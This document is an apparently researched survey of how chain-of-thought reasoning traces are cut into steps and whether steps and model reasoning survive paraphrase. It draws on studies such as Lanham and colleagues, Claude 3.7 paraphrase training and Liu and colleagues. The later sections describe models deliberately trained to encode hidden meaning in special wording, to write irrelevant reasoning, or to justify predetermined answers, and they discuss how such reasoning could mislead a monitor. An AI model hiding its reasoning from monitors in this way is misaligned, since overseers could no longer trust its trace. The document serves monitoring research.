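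Looser versions of entailment aren't transitive, even if the judgements are perfect. For short claims from biographies, Farquhar and colleagues count two answers as matching if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. By that rule, "Some pencils are left" matches both "66 pencils are left" and "56 pencils are left", which contradict each other. *Intent Factored Generation* relaxes entailment to similarity, which isn't transitive either, so it compares every pair of texts.

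A high cosine similarity can still be good evidence that two passages have the same content, but it isn't what makes their content the same. It is like similar handwriting, which is only evidence that one person wrote two letters.

### Grouping the steps of a thousand traces

Interpretability researchers ran into this problem when they tried to map all the ways a model reasons about one question. They collected 1,000 traces for each prompt, most from gpt-oss-20b. Many sentences recurred with small changes, such as "2 divides product: yes" and "That's divisible by 2 obviously". If they could put such sentences into one group, each trace would become a path through a graph whose nodes are groups.

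They first cut the traces into chunks, using hand-written rules that split any sentence containing more than one move, such as stating a fact and then checking a condition. In the early version of their method, they merged any two chunks whose embeddings were similar enough, then merged any two groups that GPT-4o mini labelled as the same. This produced huge groups in which neighbouring chunks resembled each other but the first had almost nothing in common with the last. They compare this to a word ladder, a puzzle in which you turn one word into another by changing one letter at a time.

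To fix this, the program's new first stage merges two groups only if every chunk in one has a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 with every chunk in the other. It starts with the closest groups and stops when no merger meets the condition. This rule would put the arrows at 0° and 60° in separate groups. The arrow at 30° could join either of them, and since it is equally close to both, the program has to choose arbitrarily.

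In the second stage, which handles borderline cases, the language model sees a few sentences from each of two groups whose average similarity is above 0.75 and judges whether to merge them. A standard algorithm for finding tightly connected clusters in a network then combines groups only if the model has matched roughly half or more of the possible pairs. The team found that requiring every pair to match was too strict. Using embeddings first also avoids having the language model compare every pair of chunks. At about 33 chunks per trace, 1,000 traces would give over 500 million pairs, far too many for the model to check one by one.

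Across six test prompts, the traces averaged 316 tokens and became paths of 33 nodes. Much of that reduction may come from cutting the traces into steps, since each node covers about ten tokens, the length of a short clause. The graph for a whole collection took up 35 times less space than the traces, which is a better sign of repetition.

The team looked through the groups and found that most made sense and a few were poor. To test whether the graph kept anything useful, they used it to predict how often the model would reach the right answer from a given beginning of a trace. They measured this rate by taking about 100 beginnings per prompt and having the model continue each one 150 times. To predict the rate from the graph, they found the 20 traces that had passed through the most similar sequence of groups and averaged their results. Groups counted for more if nearly all the traces that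 passed through them ended the same way. The beginnings came from the traces used to build the graph, which probably improved the predictions a little, because each beginning perfectly matches its own trace.

They tuned the method on one competition problem and tested it on six puzzles, such as how many holes there are in the two halves of a bagel after a vertical cut. (There are none.) For comparison, they used:

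- Gemini 3 Pro, which saw the beginning and either no sample traces or 20 of them;
- the similarity between the whole beginning and each whole trace, as single embeddings;
- the similarity between their sentences or chunks, without any groups;
- a constant guess of 50%.

The graph had the lowest average error, about the same as Gemini's when Gemini saw 20 traces. The constant guess did better than Gemini without traces and better than all the methods that used embeddings without groups. The team concedes that nothing did very well by this measure. The graph was strongest where the beginning had almost settled the outcome. Where the chances were closest to even, it did worse than the methods without groups, but those predicted between 30% and 50% for most beginnings anyway.

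Grouping therefore seems to help, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The methods without groups also lacked the extra weight given to groups that nearly always lead to one outcome, and the team's own method did clearly worse when they removed that weight.

The method did about equally well when the team used ordinary sentences instead of carefully designed chunks. The rule for merging steps mattered more, at least for this task, because the groups were usable only with the stricter rule.

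### The same strategy

The team also tried a much coarser grouping, in which two passages belong together if the model is using the same strategy in both. Gemini read about 100 of the 1,000 traces for a problem and listed the main strategies, with phrases typical of each. A program then searched all the traces for those phrases. All text between two phrases typical of the same strategy got the same label, and each labeled stretch had to be at least a couple of sentences long.

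They applied this to the base-16 problem from Bogdan and colleagues' study. The traces used two strategies. One was to count four binary digits for each base-16 digit and remove the leading zero, and the other was to convert the number to decimal first. Many traces went back and forth between the two to check the result, some six times.

"The same step" now means part of the same plan. A sentence that sets up the conversion to decimal and a sentence that carries out one of its multiplications count as the same step, even though they say different things and neither entails the other in any ordinary sense. With the pencils, wordings A, B and C all use one strategy, which is to multiply and then subtract. A model could instead work out that 30 pencils are three full boxes and 6 more, which leaves nine boxes minus 6 pencils, also 66. Comparing final answers would match this solution with A,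 but comparing strategies would not.

The strategy labels passed some simple checks. In one, the team wrote a prompt that required the model to choose between two explanations for a software fault, each with its own follow-up tests, and the graph showed the expected two branches. But Gemini chose the list of strategies, and a longer list would have split some of those strategies.

*Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes each step by the eigenvalues of a matrix that compares its tokens' vectors with one another, then groups steps with similar eigenvalues. The eigenvalues measure how the vectors are spread out, and they stay the same if all the vectors rotate together. Two steps about unrelated subjects could therefore fall into one group because their tokens' vectors are arranged similarly. Such groups might reveal a common pattern in how traces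 develop, but a monitor couldn't use them to tell whether a model had repeated a claim.

### The threshold in Thought Anchors

A similarity threshold can also affect measurements of other things, such as a sentence's importance. Bogdan and colleagues calculate importance using only replacements that differ in meaning from the original sentence, which they define as a cosine similarity below 0.8. They chose 0.8 because it was the median across all pairs of original and replacement sentences in their data, so about half of the replacements count as different. The threshold therefore depends on how much this model varies its sentences, rather than on a judgment about when the meaning changes.

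Moving the threshold would change the results in a predictable way. In the earlier pencil example, 32 of the 40 replacements that differed in meaning led to 66, which gave an importance of about 0.14. Suppose a higher threshold also lets in 20 rewordings, 19 of which lead to 66. The share that reaches 66 rises from 80% to 85%, and the importance falls to about 0.07.

A lower threshold excludes more rewordings but leaves less data, so a single continuation can change the result substantially. With only eight replacements left, for example, the importance is about 0.23 if six of them lead to 66 and about 0.04 if seven do.

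A lower threshold would leave calculations with the fewest usable replacements and the noisiest scores, because the model usually replaces a calculation with something similar. It often replaces a plan or an expression of doubt with something quite different.

Embeddings' weakness with numbers could matter more. If the model replaces "so there are 96" with "so there are 86", the cosine is probably well above 0.8, so the method would discard the replacement as a rewording, even though this kind of replacement changes the final answer. By removing the cases in which a calculation went wrong, the filter may create some of the gap in importance between plans and calculations. Bogdan and colleagues could check this by counting any replacement with a different number as a different sentence, whatever its cosine.

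## Do step boundaries survive paraphrase and changes of syntax?

The direct way to test whether steps depend on wording is to reword a trace, cut both versions with the same method, and see whether the boundaries fall at the same points in the argument. No published study seems to have done this for reasoning traces, or at least none that is easy to find. But for the simpler segmenters we can work out much of the answer from their rules, and experiments on related tasks help with the rest.

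### Four edits to the pencil solution

To show what each edit does, the pencil solution needs some layout and some marker phrases. Here it is in three paragraphs:

> "12 boxes hold 8 pencils each, so there are 96."
>
> "But 30 are sold."
>
> "Therefore 66 are left."

The example has four pieces of content: the factors (F, 12 boxes of 8), the product (P, 96), the sale (S, 30) and the remainder (R, 66). A segmenter groups these pieces into steps. In FP / S / R, for example, the factors and the product share a step, while the sale and the remainder each have their own.

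Each of the following edits starts again from the version above:

- *No line breaks*: the same words run on in one paragraph.
- *Split sentence*: the first paragraph becomes "12 boxes hold 8 pencils each. So there are 96."
- *Synonyms*: "But" becomes "Yet", and "Therefore" becomes "It follows that".
- *Passive and reordering*: the three paragraphs become "30 pencils are sold", "But there were 96 at first, because 8 were held by each of 12 boxes" and "Therefore 66 are left".

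The results in the table are derived, not measured. The marker column applies Nie and colleagues' rule without its minimum length. Under that rule, "But" always starts a step, while "Therefore" starts one only after a blank line, so removing the line breaks leaves only the cut at "But". The column also assumes that neither synonym is on the list. The last column is a guess at how a capable language model would cut.

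| Version | Blank lines | Sentences | Marker phrases | Second language model (probable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | FP / S / R | FP / S / R | FP / S / R | FP / SR |
| No line breaks | FPSR | FP / S / R | FP / SR | FP / SR |
| Split sentence | FP / S / R | F / P / S / R | FP / S / R | FP / SR |
| Synonyms | FP / S / R | FP / S / R | FPSR | FP / SR |
| Passive and reordering | S / PF / R | S / PF / R | S / PF / R | Can't be FP / SR |

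For every rule that relies on surface marks, some edit changes the step boundaries without changing the arithmetic. Joining sentences can affect more of these rules than splitting sentences does, because joining two sentences from neighbouring paragraphs also removes the blank line between them, which changes both the first and second columns.

The last row is less expected. The three simple rules still group the content as before, though in a different order, because each piece that had its own paragraph still has one. The language model's answer held for the other edits, but it has to change here because the multiplication now comes between the sale and the remainder, as in wording C. The model had grouped those two as one subtraction. The reordering causes this change, since using the passive without reordering, as in "8 pencils are held by each of 12 boxes, so there are 96", would leave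 the whole table as it was.

The table leaves out cuts at drops in confidence because the words alone don't determine them, but the effect of paraphrasing on these cuts is partly predictable. One synonym near the start can shift the probability of every later token. The model that wrote the original also usually assigns a lower probability to a paraphrase than to its own words. Suppose 2% of the original's tokens fall below the threshold for a cut. If 4% of the paraphrase's tokens fall below the same threshold, the paraphrase is cut twice as often, even though the reasoning is the same.

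### Throwing away the line breaks

Layout varies enough in real traces to affect how many steps a segmenter finds. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) cuts the same traces at blank lines and at single line breaks. The median trace from a Mistral model had 2 steps under the first rule and 8 under the second. For the study's reference model, the medians were 7 and 25. The prompt had told the models to put each step on its own line, but the segmenter split at blank lines. In one sample, the study excluded 14 traces, 13 of which had fewer than two steps under the blank-line rule. All 14 had at least two when cut at single line breaks. The share of traces excluded ranged from 0 to 14% across four models, so formatting partly determined which traces the study analyzed.

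Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a similar problem in *ProcessBench* when they collected solutions from twelve models for experts to check. Some solutions had many blank lines, which split them into short, logically incomplete steps, while others had few and combined several parts of the argument in long paragraphs. Zheng and colleagues attributed this to differences in style between solutions and to the randomness of generation, so even one model can lay out similar work in different ways. The experts had to identify the earliest wrong paragraph, and the differences in paragraph size made it hard to apply one standard.

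To solve this, they replaced every line break with a space and had a large Qwen model insert new ones. The model altered the text in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and they removed any solution whose final answer had changed. They report that this made the steps uniform in size, but errors were still hard to place. Among faulty solutions to the hardest set of problems, the first three experts agreed in only 47.8% of cases, and that figure excludes solutions on which no three of five experts could agree.

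Deleting the line breaks before segmentation removes the effect of one of the four edits. Two copies of a solution that differ only in their line breaks become identical, so any difference between their new boundaries must be due to chance. Using synonyms or changing the sentence length or word order could still move the boundaries. Zheng and colleagues' statistics describe the newly segmented solutions and don't show how many of the old boundaries moved.

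Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, applied the same treatment to long traces with many self-corrections. They objected that splitting at blank lines produced pieces without coherent meaning, and so many of them that labelling became a burden. They removed the line breaks from about 2,000 traces and had language models cut them again. The models had to merge related statements, keep distinct units of reasoning apart, and control the number and length of steps. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the result to write its own separators.

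On AIME problems, that model's traces averaged 12,908 tokens in 25.8 steps, or about 500 tokens per step. The traces that Belkhiter and colleagues cut at blank lines were about as long (roughly 13,100 tokens) but had 469 steps, 18 times as many. Some of the gap comes from using different models, but that alone is unlikely to explain an 18-fold difference on the same kind of problem.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether their process reward model still worked on traces cut in a different way. The model had to pick a correct solution from ten, at most two of which were right. It did so on 53.3% of problems when they cut the text at phrases that signal reflection, and on 50.0% when they cut it at blank lines. The scores of three other reward models changed by at most 3.4 percentage points in either direction. The contest has 30 problems, so each of these differences is at most one problem.

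This is much weaker evidence than it appears that the cut hardly matters, because these tests use the score of the last step as the score of the whole solution, and the model has read the whole solution by then. Moving the earlier boundaries moves the separators but leaves the text the same. The boundaries would matter far more in a test that asked the reward model to find the first wrong step.

### Marker phrases and habits of style

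Marker phrases differ from model to model, so Banfi and colleagues built a separate list for each one they studied. Within one model, the phrases were consistent across questions and subjects. They suggest that this may reflect conventions the models learned in the later stages of training, and warn that the phrases and the minimum length may need adjusting for new data.

The training history of two of their models supports this explanation. Both are Qwen models trained on about 800,000 traces related to DeepSeek-R1, with no reinforcement learning of their own. They learned to reason by imitating another model's text, and a model trained this way will copy the phrasing along with the method.

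*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) reports that "therefore" is frequent in traces from the Qwen3 models and the distilled DeepSeek models but less common in those from GPT-OSS. If a GPT-OSS model draws as many conclusions as a Qwen3 model but introduces them with other words, a parser that cuts at "therefore" will find fewer steps in the GPT-OSS traces. The traces would in effect be paraphrases of each other, so the parser would fail the synonym test.

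Another possibility is that GPT-OSS really does stop to draw conclusions less often. Counting words can't distinguish the two explanations. That would require finding the places in GPT-OSS traces where a conclusion follows from earlier work and checking what appears there instead of "therefore". The paper describes a mixture of cues shared by all the models and habits particular to each. That seems a fair reading, and it means marker phrases may still track real changes of direction within one model even if the list doesn't carry over to another.

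### The same facts in a different syntax

The closest measured counterpart to the fourth edit comes from open information extraction, in which a program turns a sentence into short records of who did what, when and where. If two sentences contain the same facts, the program should produce equivalent records for both. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preserving Knowledge Invariance*, built 1,272 groups of sentences to test this. Each group has nearly four sentences on average, all stating the same facts in different syntax. In one group, a sentence gives a politician's office before his election, and another reverses the order. A paraphrasing program wrote the variants, and people corrected them and annotated the facts in each.

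Qi and colleagues scored six extraction systems on the original sentences, and then on whichever sentence in each group of paraphrases the system handled worst. The six systems' F1 scores fell by 13 to 20 points, and the best system's fell from 55.2 to 35.8. ChatGPT, with ten worked examples in its prompt, fell from 51.6 to 27.5.

Part of that drop would occur even if syntax made no difference, because taking the worst of several scores lowers the average. Suppose a system scores either 40 or 70 on each sentence, with equal chances, whatever the syntax. It averages 55 across all sentences, but about 42 on the worst of four. The systems' scores also varied more within a group when its sentences differed more in syntax. This is better evidence that syntax matters, because picking the worst sentence wouldn't produce that pattern. *Syntactically Robust Training on Partially-Observed Data for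 Open Information Extraction* (2023) also reports that performance declines as syntax moves further from that of the training data.

These are mostly small, older systems, and extracting a record is a different task from placing a boundary. But more recent language models have the problem too. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) tested two of them on turning mathematical statements into code for proof-checking software. Close paraphrases of a statement changed how faithful the code was and whether it compiled.

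### Splitting text into claims

Fact-checkers avoid the problem of order by having a language model rewrite a text as a list of short claims, rather than cutting it into consecutive pieces. The bracketed multiplication in wording B of the pencil solution can then become a separate item, and wordings A, B and C could all yield the same list. However, it is difficult to decide how finely to split the text.

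*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) uses biographies that 12 language models wrote of 500 people. An existing measure, FActScore, splits each biography into claims and reports the percentage that Wikipedia or another source supports. When Wanner and colleagues changed only the method of splitting, the FActScore for the same biographies changed too.

For example, one of their sentences describes Charles Babbage as "a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic". Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher, and he didn't review food. If the sentence is split into "a French mathematician" and "a philosopher and food critic", both claims are false and it scores 0%. It scores 50% when split into four claims, one for each attribute.

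The coarsest method produced 20.0 claims per biography that the original sentences supported, and the finest produced 42.3. Wanner and colleagues designed the finest method themselves, using Bertrand Russell's idea of atomic facts and an analysis of sentences that builds on Donald Davidson's work. Each of its claims states one property of a thing or one relation between two things. The worked examples in the prompt mattered most. Two methods with the same examples but different instructions both produced about 32 supported claims per biography. So calling a claim "atomic" doesn't by itself determine its size, which the model takes from the examples.

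Later studies suggest that small faults in splitting matter less than how finely the text is split. *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, includes a manual review of 120 split passages. The review found problems in 11, mostly slight changes of meaning or incomplete splits. Correcting them changed the scores of the affected passages by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 over all 120. This is consistent with Wanner and colleagues, because the corrections repaired individual mistakes without changing how finely the passages were split overall.

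Whether splitting helps also depends on what the checker does next. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) finds that splitting improves fact-checking when each claim comes with its own evidence and reliable labels, but can have no effect or make results worse when the evidence is coarse or the labels are noisy. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) compares a fixed set of six slots (who, what, when, where, why and how) with a list of whatever length the claim requires. The fixed slots broke short claims into fragments too vague to check, a problem the flexible list avoided.

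### An experiment that would test it

A sound test would use traces from several model families, because their layout and marker phrases differ. Each trace would need several paraphrases for each kind of edit, from more than one rewriter, so that we could separate the effect of rewording from one rewriter's habits. A hundred traces, with three paraphrases for each of four kinds of edit, would give 1,200 reworded traces.

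Some edits should change only one passage, so that researchers can see whether rewording it moves boundaries elsewhere. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) uses a similar prompt, which tells a model to find the reasoning step about halfway through a trace, paraphrase only that step, and return everything else unchanged. Here, researchers should mark the passage themselves, because otherwise the rewriting model determines what counts as a step before the test begins. A program can check that the rest of the text is identical, but people should check that the paraphrase keeps every number and every dependency.

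The two versions then have to be aligned by content, since positions in the text no longer correspond. People who haven't seen any segmentation would list the smallest pieces of content, like F, P, S and R, and mark where each one occurs in every version. They should match by meaning, because matching by shared words gives too little credit to paraphrases. When *CREDENCE* (2026) compared lists of claims with reference lists, matching by meaning gave scores 15 to 44 points higher than matching by shared words.

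Once the order can change, it is easier to compare groups than boundaries. For every pair of pieces, we ask whether the segmenter put them in the same step:

agreement = (pairs grouped alike in both versions) / (all pairs).

Four pieces make six pairs. In the table, removing the line breaks changes the blank-line rule's output from FP / S / R to FPSR. The two versions agree on only one pair, F and P, so the score is 1/6. Reordering changes the sentence rule's output from FP / S / R to S / PF / R, which is the same grouping, so the score is 1. In a long trace, almost all pairs are in different steps in both versions, which pushes the score towards 1 whatever the segmenter does. The score therefore needs a correction for chance, as in Cohen's kappa.

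The most important control is to run the same segmenter twice on unchanged text. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang and colleagues say that a language model's boundaries vary from one run to the next, so some disagreement would appear without any rewording. The effect of wording is what remains:

effect = agreement(original, original again) − agreement(original, paraphrase).

If two segmentation runs on the original agree at 0.80, a paraphrase that agrees with the original at 0.78 has had almost no effect on the boundaries, while a figure of 0.50 would show a large effect. The segmenter also must not edit the text. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) describes a way to prevent this, in which software feeds the finished trace to the model and the model decides only whether to place a marker between consecutive fragments.

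A segmenter could also be stable because it ignores the content. One that divided every trace into ten equal parts, for example, would do well on paraphrases of similar length. The experiment should therefore include edits that change the reasoning, such as deleting a calculation or adding a check. A good segmenter would divide the reasoning differently after these edits but not after a paraphrase.

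Vocabulary edits and syntax edits need separate scores. A vocabulary edit changes words but keeps the clause order and punctuation, while a syntax edit changes voice, order or nesting but keeps as many content words as possible. A free paraphrase changes both vocabulary and syntax, so a low score on it wouldn't show which change was responsible.

The best evidence that steps depend on wording would be a large effect of vocabulary edits on several segmenters that divide text by content. Both versions would have the same content in the same order, so little besides the words could explain the change. A large effect on blank-line or marker rules alone would be much weaker evidence, because we already expect it from the table and it would apply to those rules, not to steps in general. The best evidence against wording-dependence would be an effect near zero for both kinds of edit, across segmenters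 from different model families, together with a clear change in the steps when the reasoning changes.

A mixed result seems likelier, with little effect from vocabulary and a larger one from syntax. The pencil table suggests that the syntax effect would arise because a segmenter can't group two passages that are no longer next to each other, not because steps depend on grammar. Researchers could check this by letting the segmenter give the same label to separate passages. If the effect then disappeared, the segmenter had recognised the same steps in both versions but couldn't mark them because it had to cut the text into consecutive pieces.

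## Does the model's reasoning survive rewording?

A paraphrase can move every step boundary in a trace and still keep all the information the model needs to solve the problem. In the pencil solution, a model should still write 66 after reading "there are 96" and "30 are sold" in one paragraph instead of two. Whether the reasoning still works after rewording is therefore a separate question from where the steps fall, and researchers have tested it more directly.

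### How to read a paraphrase test

In the simplest test, researchers reword some or all of a trace and check whether the model still reaches the right answer as often as before. If it does, the content probably carried the reasoning, because the original phrasing is no longer there to help. If the model does worse, there are three possible explanations:

- *The wording mattered.* The model relied on something in the phrasing that isn't part of its ordinary meaning.
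- *The paraphrase lost content.* If "so there are 96" becomes "so there are nearly 100", the model can no longer subtract 30 and get 66.
- *The text became unfamiliar.* A pencil solution in the style of a legal contract could contain all the right numbers, but a model that has rarely seen arithmetic in that style may continue it badly.

An unchanged score is also ambiguous. The model may not have needed the trace at all, or the paraphrase may have left most of the original phrasing in place. To rule out the first possibility, we also need to know how well the model does with no trace. We can then express the damage as a share of what the trace was worth:

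share lost = (accuracy with original − accuracy with paraphrase) / (accuracy with original − accuracy without a trace).

Suppose a model gets 90% of problems right with its own traces, 87% with paraphrased traces and 30% with no trace. Its own traces raise accuracy by 60 points, and the paraphrases lose 3 of those points, or 5% of the gain. If the model gets 89% right with no trace, its own traces add only one point, so there is almost no gain for the test to measure.

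### Rewording the opening of a trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran an early version of this test on a 175-billion-parameter model in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They thought training might have taught the model to put useful information into its phrasing, for example by rewarding right answers while discouraging long ones.

The model answered questions from eight multiple-choice tasks, and its traces averaged only four sentences. A language model reworded the first one or more sentences of each trace. It wasn't given the question, so it had no basis for steering the text towards the right answer. The original model then continued from the reworded opening and chose an answer. Lanham and colleagues didn't simply reword whole traces, because the last sentences usually state the answer and any fair paraphrase would repeat it.

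Accuracy stayed close to the original on almost all tasks, no matter how much of the beginning of the chain of thought was paraphrased. Lanham and colleagues conclude that the particular phrasing is unlikely to explain why writing a chain of thought helps.

On most of the tasks, though, the trace gave the model little help, so there was little to explain. It raised accuracy from 28% to 43% on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but changed it by less than 5 points on each of the other seven tasks and lowered it on one of them. On the easiest science questions, the model got 96% right with or without the trace, so a paraphrase that destroyed all the reasoning might have made no difference. Most of the evidence therefore comes from AQuA.

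Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the trace raised accuracy by only about one point, yet cutting it short changed the model's answers more than on any other task except AQuA. The model was evidently using the trace, but doing so made about as many answers wrong as it corrected. A paraphrase could likewise change answers without changing accuracy. Counting how often the model kept its original answer would have been a more sensitive test.

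Another of their experiments makes the AQuA result more convincing. They put a mistake into a sentence instead of rewording it, then let the model continue. Their summary measure, roughly the average share of answers that changed, was 0.52 on AQuA and 0.07 on the easiest science questions. So on AQuA the model's answers depended heavily on what the sentences claimed, while rewording the sentences had little effect on its accuracy.

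### Training on reworded traces

Today's reasoning models write much longer traces, and reinforcement learning gives them more opportunity to develop habits of phrasing that happen to help. In 2025, researchers tested for such habits in an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They took 10,000 of its math traces that ended in correct answers and had an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase them. They then trained one copy of the base model, which had not yet learned to reason at length, on the original traces and another copy on the paraphrases.

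If the original traces had worked partly through their phrasing, the copy trained on paraphrases should have done worse. On 1,500 problems from MATH, a standard benchmark, the two copies did almost equally well. The researchers' estimates imply a gap of about 1.4 percentage points, and the sampling error on each score was about 1 point. Having a trace at all raised the score by more than 50 points, so paraphrasing removed less than 3% of that gain.

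The true contribution of the wording could be larger, because the paraphrases may not have removed all of it. If paraphrasing removes a fraction *b* of whatever the wording contributes, then

contribution of wording = gap / *b*.

One of the researchers argued that the paraphrases had surely removed at least a fifth of whatever the wording contributed. With *b* = 0.2, the wording could have contributed at most 1.4 / 0.2 = 7 points, still a small part of the 50. A 5-point gap on a future model would raise that limit to 25 points, and he said he would find such a gap very concerning. He called the argument rough, partly because the benefits of reasoning may not simply add up. A small amount of readable reasoning might account for most of the 50 points.

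The researchers trained on the paraphrases to avoid the third explanation, that the text is unfamiliar to the model. The more obvious test is to paraphrase each paragraph as the model writes it, so that the model always continues from paraphrased text. But in an exploratory trial, the model did 7% worse on MATH when the researchers asked it to put its thoughts into tagged blocks, without any paraphrasing. A similar drop in a live paraphrase test could come entirely from the strange format.

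Several variations support the main result:

- Weaker base models did much worse overall, but about equally badly with either kind of trace.
- When the researchers deleted 20% of the words at random, the accuracy of one weaker model fell sharply, again by about the same amount for originals and paraphrases.
- Models trained to write no reasoning, or to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, did poorly, so the benefit of a trace doesn't come just from having more tokens in which to compute.

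When the researchers cut the traces into chunks and paraphrased each chunk separately, the results were slightly worse. These paraphrases had a less consistent style, and the researchers kept the ones whose length had changed a lot, which they had removed in the main experiment. Either difference could explain the worse results even if the model's reasoning doesn't depend on the original wording.

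The published examples show that the paraphrases also changed some of the content. In a problem about a rectangle, the original model remarks that it has been making things too complicated, and the paraphrase replaces this with "This is wrong. Let's try something different." In a trigonometry problem, the original model correctly gets −2 and then double-checks it. The paraphrase inserts "This is wrong" before the check. The model trained on these paraphrases learned the phrase and used it after its own correct statements.

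Accuracy hardly fell, so such remarks may not matter much for solving problems. They matter a good deal for monitoring, because a false announcement of an error would mislead a monitor looking for the first error in a trace. A paraphrase can therefore preserve what the model needs to reach the answer and still make the trace an unreliable record of how it got there.

The experiment also leaves the original Claude model out of the final comparison. Another model learned to reason from the reworded text about as well as from the original, which suggests that the phrasing mattered little. But the experiment didn't test what the original model would do if someone reworded its reasoning halfway through. All the problems were mathematical, so the result may not extend to subjects where the reasoning is less explicit.

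### A score for dependence on wording

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, turned the paraphrase test into a score that developers could track during training. They record the probability *p*ₒ that the model gives its answer after the original trace, and the probability *p*ₚ that it gives the same answer after a paraphrase. Then

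paraphrasability = (ln *p*ₚ − ln *p*ₒ) / −(ln *p*ₚ + ln *p*ₒ).

The score is 0 if the paraphrase doesn't change the answer's probability, and approaches −1 as that probability falls to 0. If the probability of 66 falls from 0.9 to 0.5 when we reword the pencil solution, the score is about −0.74.

The score is very sensitive to small changes in probability when the model is almost certain. A fall in the answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.98 gives a score of −0.34, while a fall from 0.20 to 0.10 gives only −0.18, even though the paraphrase has halved the probability in the second case. Scores from easy and hard problems are therefore difficult to compare.

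To check that the score detects what it should, Liu and colleagues trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter open model to reason in faulty ways. One learned to rely on special wording that hides the ordinary content of its reasoning. Another learned to write reasoning about an unrelated task before giving its answer. A third received the correct answer in advance and learned to write a justification for it. They also trained a normal copy for comparison.

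They used two more scores, one for removing the trace and one for replacing it with an irrelevant trace of the same length. The table shows what they expected.

| What the model learned to do | Does removing the trace hurt? | Does paraphrasing it hurt? | Does an irrelevant trace hurt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason normally | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rely on special wording | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write about an unrelated task | Yes | No | No |
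| Justify an answer it already has | No | No prediction | No prediction |

Only the combination of scores separates normal reasoning from the other cases. A model whose trace is about an unrelated task should also pass the paraphrase test, because it doesn't use the trace's content.

The tasks were better suited to the test than most in the 2023 study. Liu and colleagues chose three kinds of puzzle that another small model solved less than 20% of the time without a reasoning trace and more than 90% of the time with one.

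As expected, paraphrasability distinguished the model that relied on special wording from the normal one. But the signal was weak, and it was clearest early in training and tended to fade. With different paraphrasers and settings, the wording-dependent model's average score ranged from −0.020 to −0.048, with standard deviations of 0.043 to 0.059. If the scores follow a bell curve, between a fifth and a third of its traces would score above zero. The measure therefore can't reliably show from a single trace whether a model relies on special wording, but it could from the average of several hundred.

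These averages also correspond to very small effects. For an answer that starts with a probability of 90%, the middle of the three averages, −0.037, means a fall to about 89.3%. So paraphrasing barely affected a model that the researchers had trained to depend on its wording. The model may have learned this dependence imperfectly, since Liu and colleagues found it hard to instil without lowering accuracy, or the paraphrases may have kept much of the special wording. In either case, a score near zero is only modest evidence that an ordinary model doesn't depend on its wording.

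The experiment also shows how the first two explanations of a drop can overlap. A paraphraser keeps the content it can detect, so it will lose any content that is only in the choice of words. In that case, "the wording mattered" and "the paraphrase lost content" describe the same event.

Liu and colleagues also warn that a model trained intensively on one format may react badly to any change in its trace because the new text is unfamiliar. Its scores would then look like evidence of a fault in its reasoning. To allow for this, they compare each faulty model with a normal copy of the same model, but this assumes that the normal copy has no such faults.

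### Rewording a single step

All these tests reword long stretches of text. Rewording one step at a time could show whether some steps depend on their phrasing more than others. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) tries this with five open models on two sets of mathematics problems.

The researchers changed one step and left the rest of the trace alone. They deleted the step, replaced it with filler of the same length, had another model paraphrase it, or replaced its activations with averages taken from other contexts. Then they checked how often the model still gave the right answer.

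The four changes had highly correlated effects, and in the vast majority of cases none of them made a meaningful difference. Even deleting the step had no meaningful effect in these cases, so its content seemed to matter no more than its wording, which the paraphrase results alone would not have shown. Nikankin and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, because a model can recover what it needs from other steps.

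Their main experiments support that explanation. They took the shortest opening of each trace that was enough for the right answer, then removed as many steps as they could without losing that answer. On average, between 18% and 31% of the steps were enough. When so many steps are unnecessary, removing any one step will usually leave the answer unchanged.

The method may also have missed small effects. In the main experiments, the researchers sampled five answers for each altered trace, so the measured success rate could change only in multiples of 20 percentage points. If they used the same number here, a rewording that changed the true success rate by 5 points would often appear to have no effect.

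They did find that deleting a step or replacing it with filler generally disturbed the models' activations at later steps more than paraphrasing it did. The filler was as long as the original step, so the larger disturbance wasn't just due to a change in length. This suggests that the models process a paraphrase more like the original step than they do filler. The effect was a matter of degree, though, and didn't separate any particular kinds of step from the rest.

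Researchers could test this better by first finding steps whose deletion clearly lowers the success rate, then rewording only those. If deleting a step lowers the rate from 90% to 40% and rewording it lowers the rate to 88%, the wording or flaws in the paraphrase account for only 2 of the 50 points. They could also reword every later restatement of the step, so that the model couldn't recover the original phrasing from a later step.

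### Whether models notice the rewording

If paraphrased text disrupts a model because it is unfamiliar, we might expect the model to detect the change. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* tested this with four large open models on science, general knowledge and mathematics questions. The researchers altered half of the traces and told the models that someone might have done so.

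The models were only slightly better than chance, and often no better, at telling whether anyone had changed their reasoning, even when the researchers deleted the last half of a trace or replaced all of it with another model's solution. When the researchers paraphrased the first half and had the model continue, its guesses were sometimes worse than chance. When the models weren't warned that the text might have been changed, they didn't mention the changes.

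The researchers also told the models that exactly one step had been paraphrased and asked which one. On a set of 200 general questions, each of the four models identified the step less than 10% of the time. They found an inserted sentence about the Amazon rainforest between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, so they could identify a change when it was obvious enough.

In one of the few cases where a model spotted a paraphrased step, Kimi K2.5 had been working through a list of answer options and explaining each with "This means". The paraphrased step began "Option D suggests" instead. Kimi K2.5 picked out that sentence because it broke the pattern, although the paraphrase hadn't changed its meaning.

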